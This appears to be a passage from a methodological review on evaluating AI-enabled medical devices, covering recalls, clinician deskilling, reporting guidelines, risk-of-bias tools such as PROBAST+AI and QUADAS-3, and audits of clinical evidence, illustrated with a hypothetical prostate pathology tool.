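Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, reported that the share of early recalls was about double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) process. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the 182 recall events. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls.

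In the second study, the link between clinical testing and recalls is weaker than the raw percentages suggest. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, adjusted for other features of the devices. The largest difference was between software sold with hardware and software sold alone; companies recalled 12.1% of the former and 2.1% of the latter. After adjustment, devices with missing information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high as those with a study, but the interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so it included 1, or no difference. The researchers counted this as evidence because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher.

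Recall was more strongly linked to reports that people had used a device in a way the manufacturer did not expect. Companies recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such reports. The adjusted recall rate for these devices was about three times the rate for other devices, though this interval also just includes no difference.

*PROACTIVE-AI* uses Lee and colleagues' data to predict which newly cleared devices companies will recall. The number of patients in clinical trials was the most influential feature. Its developers present this as support from an independent method, but the method analyses the same recalls that Lee and colleagues did.

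Low recall rates are weak evidence about drift, because a company recalls a product when it recognises a fault in it, and a stain change in one hospital is not a fault in the product. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. In Ren and colleagues' study, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching problem report in the American or European databases the researchers searched, so a laboratory that relied on those databases could have had no warning. The study included too few pathology devices to list them separately.

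### Whether doctors lose skill

A tool's users can change as well as the tool. The best-known evidence is the 2025 colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland, in which doctors' detection of adenomas without AI fell by six percentage points after their centres introduced AI. According to Sánchez, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres and compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

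Other explanations are possible. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

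van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter on *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and give their attention to others. They see this as unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool fails. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. They also noted that skill loss could make AI look better than it is in randomised trials.

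A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the rate before AI.

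The Polish doctors were using AI in some examinations during the same months in which researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. However, the Norwegian result does not rule out a real loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%.

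A three-year Japanese study found that detection without AI did not decline. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per examination without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. Because the study was observational, another possible explanation is that the patients examined without AI were at higher risk.

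Nobody knows whether pathologists lose skill in the same way, because reading a still image differs from steering a camera through the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off, and tracking performance with and without AI separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in pathologists' unaided sensitivity from 95% to 90%, the laboratories would need about 430 cancers in each period. At 200 patients a week, that is more than four weeks without the tool, and the results could show a change only in the group, not in one pathologist.

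### What SQUIRE, AGREE and RIGHT cover

A laboratory that finds and corrects drift has usually done a quality-improvement project. SQUIRE 2.0, the 18-item guideline for reporting such projects, covers the problem, the local context, why the solution was expected to work, how it changed along the way, and any unintended effects. These items suit a report on a stain change well. But they don't include the software version, the cut-off, the scanner, or how many cases the tool failed to process, so a team could complete every item and still leave readers unable to tell whether the problem would affect their own laboratory.

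AGREE (23 items) and RIGHT (22 items) are checklists for the panels that write clinical practice guidelines. Both have items on how the panel found and judged the evidence, how it reached its recommendations, who paid for the work, and what conflicts of interest the members had. Neither has an item on which version of a tool a recommendation covers, or on what should happen to the recommendation when the manufacturer changes the tool.

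The gap that McGenity and Treanor found at this stage in 2022 appears to remain. Newer documents such as Yousef and colleagues' review advise laboratories on how to monitor a tool but not on how to report the results. For now, a team could follow SQUIRE 2.0, report its audit under the relevant STARD-AI items, and use DECIDE-AI's items on changes to the tool.

### How a pathology AI test reached a clinical guideline

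The evidence for ArteraAI's prostate test is a good example of what a guideline panel can use. Artera offers the test both to estimate risk and to help decide whether a man having radiotherapy should also have hormone treatment. Hormone treatment can cause hot flushes, bone loss and sexual problems, so men who would not benefit have good reason to avoid it.

A test that identifies dangerous cancers does not necessarily identify the patients a treatment will help. To show that a test does this, researchers need to compare treated patients with similar untreated patients, among both those who test positive and those who test negative. Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) made this comparison using stored biopsies in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*. They developed the model on slides from earlier radiotherapy trials and tested it on 1,594 men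 from another trial, RTOG 9408, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone treatment.

The model marked about a third of the men as positive. Among them, hormone treatment cut the rate of distant spread by about two-thirds (hazard ratio 0.34, interval 0.19 to 0.63). Among the others, it made no clear difference (0.92, interval 0.59 to 1.43). This design took a few years instead of the roughly 15 a new trial would have needed, and it kept the benefit of randomisation. But the interval for the negative group includes a 41% reduction, so the study does not prove that these men can safely skip hormone treatment. The trial also recruited men in the 1990s and early 2000s, when radiotherapy doses were lower.

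The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres whose guidelines doctors and insurers widely follow, has since included the test in its prostate cancer guideline. In July 2026, according to Imaging Technology News, CorePlus became the first laboratory in Puerto Rico to use it routinely. The announcement calls the test "guideline-recommended" without specifying for which patients or which decision. The FDA's authorisation, for example, does not cover using the test to choose hormone treatment.

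Few pathology tools can follow this route, because it needs stored slides from a randomised trial of the treatment the tool is meant to guide. The prostate tool in the running example can't, because it only detects cancer. A guideline panel would want to know whether pathologists make better diagnoses with it, and researchers can't learn that from stored slides.

### Whether fixed stages suit software that keeps changing

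The usual sequence of discovery, trial and routine use assumes that the product stays the same from one stage to the next. Software often changes, as it did during the MASAI mammography trial. If a manufacturer updates a tool every three months, a trial can never test the version on sale. This is an argument for putting less effort into a single large test and more into continuous checks.

Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, add that testing each tool once, on its own, overlooks faults that arise between tools. Two accurate programs can give unsafe advice together if they use different units or assume different kinds of patients. The paper proposes control software that would record each tool's version, intended use and evidence, block scans from untested scanners, log when doctors overrule the advice, and suspend a tool after repeated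 problems. Its example is a set of nine tools for osteoporosis, presented as a design and not a working system.

Lee and colleagues instead propose a clearance that expires unless the company supplies confirming evidence. This would let tools reach hospitals early while still requiring companies to complete the evidence to keep their clearance. Change control plans are narrower because they cover only changes the company has described in advance.

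Monitoring can replace earlier testing only if it measures the right thing on enough cases. Continuous checks can show that the tool still marks 96 of every 100 cancers, but not that patients do better because of the marks. The control chart would also usually take months to reveal a ten-point fall in sensitivity.

Xu and colleagues also keep the stages. In their plan, each component must pass its own tests, then a silent trial, then a study with clinicians in charge, then monitoring, with criteria set in advance for each step. But an update can send a tool back to an earlier step, and the amount of retesting could then depend on the change. For the prostate tool, a security fix might need only a run on stored slides, as it would during a trial. A new cut-off would need an audit of recent cases and perhaps a month-long silent trial. Using the marks to decide which sets pathologists read quickly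 would need a trial, even if the software had not changed.

Each new version also needs to be compared with the version tested in the original study, not only with the one before it. Suppose a laboratory accepts any update that lowers sensitivity by no more than one percentage point. Six updates could each pass and together lower sensitivity from 96% to 90%. The pathologists would probably not notice any single step, and the trial that justified using the tool would have tested a version that had been out of use for years.

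## Judging whether a study met the standard for its stage

A laboratory director, a journal reviewer or a member of a guideline panel usually has to judge a tool from studies that other people did. It helps to start with what the authors claim, then work out which design they used, and then check the paper against the reporting guideline for that design. After that, the reader can judge whether the result could be biased and, separately, whether it applies to their own patients. Suppose the developers of the hypothetical prostate tool publish this abstract:

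> We tested an AI tool on stored prostate biopsy slides from 100 patients with cancer and 100 without, all from our hospital. Sensitivity was 96% and specificity was 90%. The tool reduces missed diagnoses, improves patient outcomes and is ready for routine use. We followed STARD-AI.

Every figure in it could be correct, and the study would still not support the conclusion.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

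The six-stage pathway of Battiato and colleagues is useful here because it lists, for each stage, the claim a study can support, the evidence needed to support it, and a stronger claim that the same evidence does not establish.

| Stage | Claim supported | Evidence needed | Claim not yet supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | The tissue keeps the biological signal the tool needs | Records of fixation, processing and staining, with quality limits set beforehand | The images carry over between scanners, or the model is valid |
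| Image | The images carry over between the intended scanners | Tests across scanners, institutions, file formats and compression settings | The model is accurate or well calibrated |
| Model | Accuracy and calibration hold for the intended patients and setting | External validation, calibration, results for subgroups, and tests of cut-offs fixed beforehand | The tool is safe in routine work or benefits patients |
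| Workflow | Staff can use the tool safely and effectively in routine work | A prospective study of usability, workload and errors in real conditions | Decisions or outcomes improve |
| Decision | The tool changes clinical judgement appropriately | Decisions with and without the tool, including responses to wrong advice | Patients benefit |
| Outcome | Using the tool brings a net clinical benefit | A prospective comparison of effectiveness, harms and outcomes that matter to patients | Other populations, hospitals or workflows would benefit too |

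The abstract's conclusion contains claims from three different stages. "Ready for routine use" is a workflow claim, "reduces missed diagnoses" is a decision claim, and "improves outcomes" is an outcome claim. All the evidence is from the model stage, and even that evidence is incomplete because the slides came from one hospital and the developers did not report calibration. A conclusion that fits the study is "On stored slides from one hospital, the tool marked 96 of 100 patients with cancer and wrongly marked 10 of 100 without."

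A tool does not have to complete each stage before moving to the next. Battiato and colleagues say that the stages do not always follow in order and that quality control or human review can stop an error from spreading. A randomised trial that showed better outcomes would be evidence of benefit even if nobody had studied decisions separately. If the trial showed no benefit, the researchers would need evidence from the earlier stages to find out why.

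Under a strict reading of the map, almost no developer of a cancer-detection tool in pathology could claim that it benefits patients. That seems right, since developers could still test and make narrower claims, such as that the tool reduces stain requests.

### Working out the design

An abstract can mislead readers about a study's design. "Prospective", for example, may mean only that a hospital collected the slides as patients arrived, years before anyone ran the software on them. The methods section is a safer guide to whether the cases were past or current when the tool read them, whether anyone giving care saw the output, and how the researchers formed any comparison group. The invented study used past cases and had no users or comparison group, so it is a study of diagnostic accuracy with internal validation only.

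STARD-AI is the right reporting guideline for a diagnostic accuracy study, and TRIPOD+AI also applies if the paper makes claims about predicted probabilities. The reader can check the paper against each item and note what it leaves out. A statement that the study followed STARD-AI can't replace this check unless the paper includes a completed checklist.

A paper that reports several studies needs a separate judgement for each. Some studies have no accuracy figure to judge. Kachmar and colleagues give the example of programs that outline a structure in an image, which researchers score by how much the outline overlaps with one drawn by a person. Rating such a study with a tool for diagnostic accuracy gives a result whose meaning is unclear, so they recommend simply describing its methods instead.

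### Reporting, bias and applicability

Kachmar and colleagues separate three questions that readers often confuse: whether the reporting is complete, whether the result is biased, and whether it applies to the reader's own setting. Suppose the researchers left out 12 patients whose scans the tool could not read. The reporting is incomplete if the paper never mentions them. Mentioning them fixes the reporting, but the result may still be biased. If the researchers counted everyone correctly but used a scanner that the reader's laboratory does not own, the result may be unbiased and still not apply there.

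Reporting guidelines cover only the first of these questions, and risk-of-bias tools usually rate the other two separately.

### PROBAST+AI: how a model was built and how it was tested

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for models that predict or classify a disease or a future event. It replaced the 2019 version, which had 20 questions for all types of study, with 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. Both sets cover participants and data sources, predictors (the information the model uses), outcome and analysis. They share 11 questions on the first three subjects but have different questions on analysis, five for development and seven for evaluation.

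Reviewers rate a model's development for quality and its evaluation for risk of bias. Bias is a systematic difference between measured and true performance, so the term applies only to evaluation. Moons and colleagues compare a model to a manufactured product, which a company makes once but others can test many times.

One rating can be good when the other is poor. Suppose the developers of the prostate tool had trained it on only 50 cancers from one hospital, and another group then tested it on 500 consecutive cancers elsewhere and found a sensitivity of 82%. The development would be poor, but the 82% would be trustworthy. If the developers had instead trained the tool well but included the same patients in the training and test sets, the tool might be good, but the measured 96% would be unreliable.

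The evaluation questions on analysis cover most of the problems described in earlier sections. Reviewers check for leakage, too few patients, test sets with an artificially balanced share of cancers, and scores that come only from the training data. They also check whether researchers who used bootstrapping repeated every step of development, and whether they measured calibration as well as the AUC. Fairness questions appear under all four subjects rather than in a separate section.

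Reviewers answer each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or record that the paper gives no information, and then rate each subject as low, high or unclear. A single "no" does not force a high rating, so reviewers have room for judgement. In their guidance, Moons and colleagues allow reviewers to change a high risk of bias to low when a model has no external validation but its developers used a large dataset and sound internal validation. This may be reasonable for a model that uses age and blood pressure, but it needs care in pathology. Howard and colleagues showed that a model can recognise which hospital a slide came from, and a large dataset from the same hospitals would not expose this problem. The exception is safe only if the reader wants to know how the tool performs in those hospitals.

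### QUADAS-3: judging one estimate at a time

QUADAS is the standard risk-of-bias tool for studies of diagnostic accuracy. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026) differs from QUADAS-2 mainly in having reviewers rate a single accuracy estimate instead of a whole study, since one table can contain both sound and unsound figures. Suppose the prostate paper gives 96% and 90% at a cut-off fixed beforehand, and 97% and 94% at a cut-off the developers chose after seeing the test results. A reviewer can now rate the first pair at low risk of bias for the test itself and the second pair at high risk.

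The University of Bristol, which hosts the tool's website, divides the work into six phases. Reviewers state their question and describe the ideal trial that would answer it. For each study, they draw a diagram of patient flow and choose the estimates to assess. They then rate each estimate for bias and applicability, and reach an overall judgement. The ideal trial gives them a definite standard for judging a real study, even if nobody could run it.

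For the invented abstract, suppose the full paper provides the details below. Bias has four domains.

| Domain | Ideal trial | Invented study | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Includes every patient biopsied in a set period | Researchers picked 100 patients with cancer and 100 without from the archive | High |
| Index test (the tool) | Uses one version and a cut-off fixed beforehand | Paper does not say when the developers chose the cut-off | Unclear |
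| Target condition (the cancer) | A panel diagnoses every patient without seeing the tool's marks | One pathologist's original report | High |
| Analysis | Counts every patient, including failed scans | Researchers left out 12 patients with unreadable scans | High |

Picking patients from an archive tends to favour clear cases and raise both sensitivity and specificity, while cancers that the single pathologist missed would lower the specificity. Because these errors run in different directions, the reader cannot correct the 96% and 90% by taking off a few points.

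Reviewers rate applicability in only the first three domains. A hospital that wants to use the tool on patients who have had radiotherapy would have a serious concern about the participants even if all four bias ratings were low.

If the developers also claim that the tool beats pathologists, reviewers need QUADAS-C, a 2021 extension for studies that compare tests. The comparison can be unsound even if each figure is sound, for example if the tool was tested on one group of patients and the pathologists on an easier one. Kachmar and colleagues note that QUADAS-C was written for QUADAS-2, so reviewers who use it with the new version should say how they adapted it.

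QUADAS-3 is new and has so far been tested only on a small scale. *Piloting QUADAS-3* describes a trial run on five papers, a workshop with 16 people, interviews with seven researchers, and a survey of seven authors who had used it in five reviews. The feedback was mostly positive and led to changes in the wording. The paper does not report how often two reviewers working separately would give the same rating.

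### QUADAS-AI, which has no final version

Researchers announced a version of QUADAS for AI in 2021 and published a plan for developing it in 2024. Kachmar and colleagues looked for the finished tool on 30 September 2026 and did not find it.

Reviewers nevertheless report using QUADAS-AI in published reviews. *Deep learning for early diagnosis of uveal melanoma*, on an eye cancer, describes a version with five domains. *Diagnostic Performance of Deep Learning and Radiomics in Extracranial Carotid Plaque Detection*, on fatty deposits in the neck arteries, describes one with four and presents it as an established consensus tool. *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder* used a "modified" QUADAS-AI instead of PROBAST, the tool in its registered plan, and reported the change as a departure from that plan. Readers who see the name should look for the questions the reviewers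 used and treat them as the reviewers' own adaptation.

Adapting an older tool is reasonable if the reviewers say exactly what they did. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* warns that *QUADAS-2* may miss faults specific to AI, such as data leakage. To address this, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* added five questions to QUADAS-2 and set the rules for scoring them before the review started. A study received a high risk-of-bias rating in the relevant domain if its test set shared patients with the training set, or if people labelled the images after seeing the model's output.

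Reviews are hard to compare when they use different versions of a risk-of-bias tool. Kachmar and colleagues cite one review of AI for tooth decay that found a low risk of bias in every domain for 11 of 42 studies. Another review they cite used a modified QUADAS tool and rated 19 of 23 studies as low risk. The second group of studies may have been better, or the modified tool may have been more lenient. To tell which, someone would have to rate the same papers with both versions.

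### What audits of the literature have found

The older audits mostly cover AI that reads medical images. In 2019, Liu and colleagues published the review mentioned earlier, in which only 25 of 82 imaging studies had external validation. A year later, in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran and colleagues reviewed studies comparing deep learning with doctors. They found two published randomised trials and 81 non-randomised studies, only nine of them prospective. They rated 58 of the 81 at high risk of bias. In 61 of the 81 abstracts, the researchers wrote that the AI was at least as good as clinicians, so the invented abstract is a fair caricature.

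In their 2021 review of COVID-19 imaging, Roberts and colleagues put 320 papers through a quality screen based partly on reporting items from CLAIM, and 62 passed. They then applied the original PROBAST to those 62 and found a high risk of bias in at least one domain for 55. A paper that describes its methods well enough to be judged may therefore still be unsound.

Reviewers applied QUADAS-2 inconsistently in systematic reviews of AI diagnostic accuracy, according to an audit cited by Kachmar and colleagues. More than half of the studies those reviews pooled had a high or unclear risk of bias in how researchers chose patients.

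Two audits of how well randomised trials follow the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline seem to conflict. Plana and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, found that none of 41 trials met every item. Thirty-eight of the trial reports lacked an explanation of how poor or missing input data were handled, and 38 lacked an analysis of the AI's errors. Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines*, examined 65 trials published after the guideline and found that the median trial met 90% of it.

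Part of the difference comes from how the two audits measured reporting. A trial that reports 13 of the 14 AI items would fail Plana and colleagues' test but score 93% on Martindale and colleagues'. The earlier audit also included trials from before CONSORT-AI existed. But even in the newer trials, authors often left out the algorithm's version and whether others could access it.

In the newest audit, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) started with products instead of papers and searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025.

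| Evidence found | Devices, of 1,357 |
|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 (2.5%) |
| Posted results | 12 (0.9%) |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 (0.9%) |
| An evaluation of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 (0.2%) |

These figures are probably underestimates, because a search can link a trial to a device only if the records identify the product. Deaths and readmissions are also the wrong outcomes to measure for many devices. A trial showing that software outlines organs faster and just as accurately could fully support its maker's claim but would not count among the three. Even so, 34 of 1,357 is so low that missed links are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

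Since 2020, randomised trials of medical AI have gone from rare to regular, and authors report them fairly completely. The audits differ in scope, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of growth. AuntMinnieEurope's *Charles Kahn on AI Advances in Radiology Publishing* (2026) reports that Kahn, a radiology editor, also sees a significant improvement in rigour and reproducibility. This is his informed impression, not a measurement, and he helped write the original CLAIM. The evidence behind the average product on sale has changed much less.

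### Whether guidelines improve reporting

The largest body of evidence is about CONSORT and ordinary treatment trials. In a 2012 Cochrane review, Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items than trials in other journals, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. Journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may already have had stricter editors.

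In a randomised experiment by Hair and colleagues (2019), the journal *PLOS ONE* required some researchers submitting animal studies to include a completed checklist for ARRIVE, the reporting guideline for animal research. None of the accepted papers in either group reported everything on the list. Requiring a checklist evidently does little if nobody compares it with the paper.

AI guidelines may have a similar weakness, since authors who say they followed CLAIM often supply no completed checklist, as noted earlier. In Martindale and colleagues' audit, only 10 of the 65 trials mentioned CONSORT-AI, and only 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. The guideline is therefore unlikely to explain much of the trials' 90% median adherence to it. Most authors would report some of its items anyway, such as the fact that the trial involves AI.

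Guidelines seem to help modestly, and more where editors and reviewers use them. For example, a reviewer with the STARD-AI checklist can ask the prostate tool's developers when they chose the cut-off, while they can still add the answer to the paper.

### Too many checklists

Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues found 27 AI reporting guidelines published from 2020 to 2025, although they searched only for free articles in English (*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, 2026). Mese and colleagues published another, a checklist for foundation models, in February 2026. López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues used a wider definition and counted 46 frameworks (*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies, Real-World Applicability*, 2026).

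The count of 27 is slightly inflated because it includes PROBAST+AI twice, once jointly with TRIPOD+AI, and APPRAISE-AI, a 24-item tool for scoring studies. Most of the rest cover a particular field or study design, so the developers of the prostate tool would need one or two of them for any one paper. The complaint is fairer for generative AI, where at least six of the 27 overlap to some degree and a team has to read several to find out which applies.

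The guidelines also vary in quality. When Vinay and colleagues scored them with AGREE II, the original CLAIM got 29% for rigour of development and SPIRIT-AI got 98%. But AGREE II is for clinical practice guidelines and fits checklists badly. One fault recorded against PROBAST+AI is that it does not clearly present the options for managing the patient's condition, which a risk-of-bias tool could not do.

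López Medina and colleagues rated only 11.4% of frameworks as methodologically rigorous. To earn that rating, a framework had to require validation on independent external data and take account of the study's design. Most of the 46 frameworks are reporting guidelines, which are meant to make authors state whether they did an external validation, so a low share is to be expected. The review is more useful as a warning to hospitals, because 88% of the frameworks are aimed at research and few will help a manager decide whether to install a tool.

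### Checklists as scores

Reviewers often rate a study's quality by the percentage of checklist items its paper reports, which can mislead because some items matter more than others. Suppose two papers on the prostate tool each cover 36 of STARD-AI's 40 items. One leaves out the funding, the registration number and two other administrative details. The other leaves out the reference standard, the choice of patients, the data split and the cut-off. Both score 90%, but only the first reports enough for a reader to judge the study.

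Using a checklist from the wrong field gives a misleading score. Kachmar and colleagues describe a dental review that gave ten studies an average of 74.4% on the Radiomics Quality Score. That checklist is for studies that calculate a set of predefined measurements from an image, but the ten studies used neural networks that detect objects directly, so some of the items did not fit.

Scores are properly used to show which items a whole field tends to leave out and whether this improves. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system for this purpose. Kachmar and colleagues accept such scores if reviewers count only the items that apply and set no threshold between "good" and "poor" papers. They would also judge each paper by the version of the guideline available when its authors submitted it.

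### Good reporting of a weak study

A study with a complete reporting checklist can still be unsound, as the small CONFIDENT trials showed. Moons and colleagues worry about a related problem, "spin", in which authors overstate a model's validity or usefulness. The study in the invented abstract could report every item of STARD-AI and still conclude that the tool improves outcomes.

A well-reported study can still be weak, and the people who write reporting guidelines do not claim otherwise. Their best argument for the guidelines is that readers need good reporting to find a study's weaknesses. Readers of CONFIDENT-B can question its adjusted result only because the researchers published the size of the tumour deposits in each group.

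Poor reporting makes bias hard to judge. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, kept the 2019 version of PROBAST because many of the studies it covered were older and did not describe leakage safeguards, calibration or cut-offs. Its reviewers expected that the newer version would mostly have recorded missing information rather than proven bias. Keeping the old version made their results comparable with earlier reviews, but it did not remove the uncertainty. If a paper does not say whether the same patients were in the training and test sets, "unclear" is the right answer, and a hospital should treat the reported accuracy as unconfirmed until the authors supply that detail.
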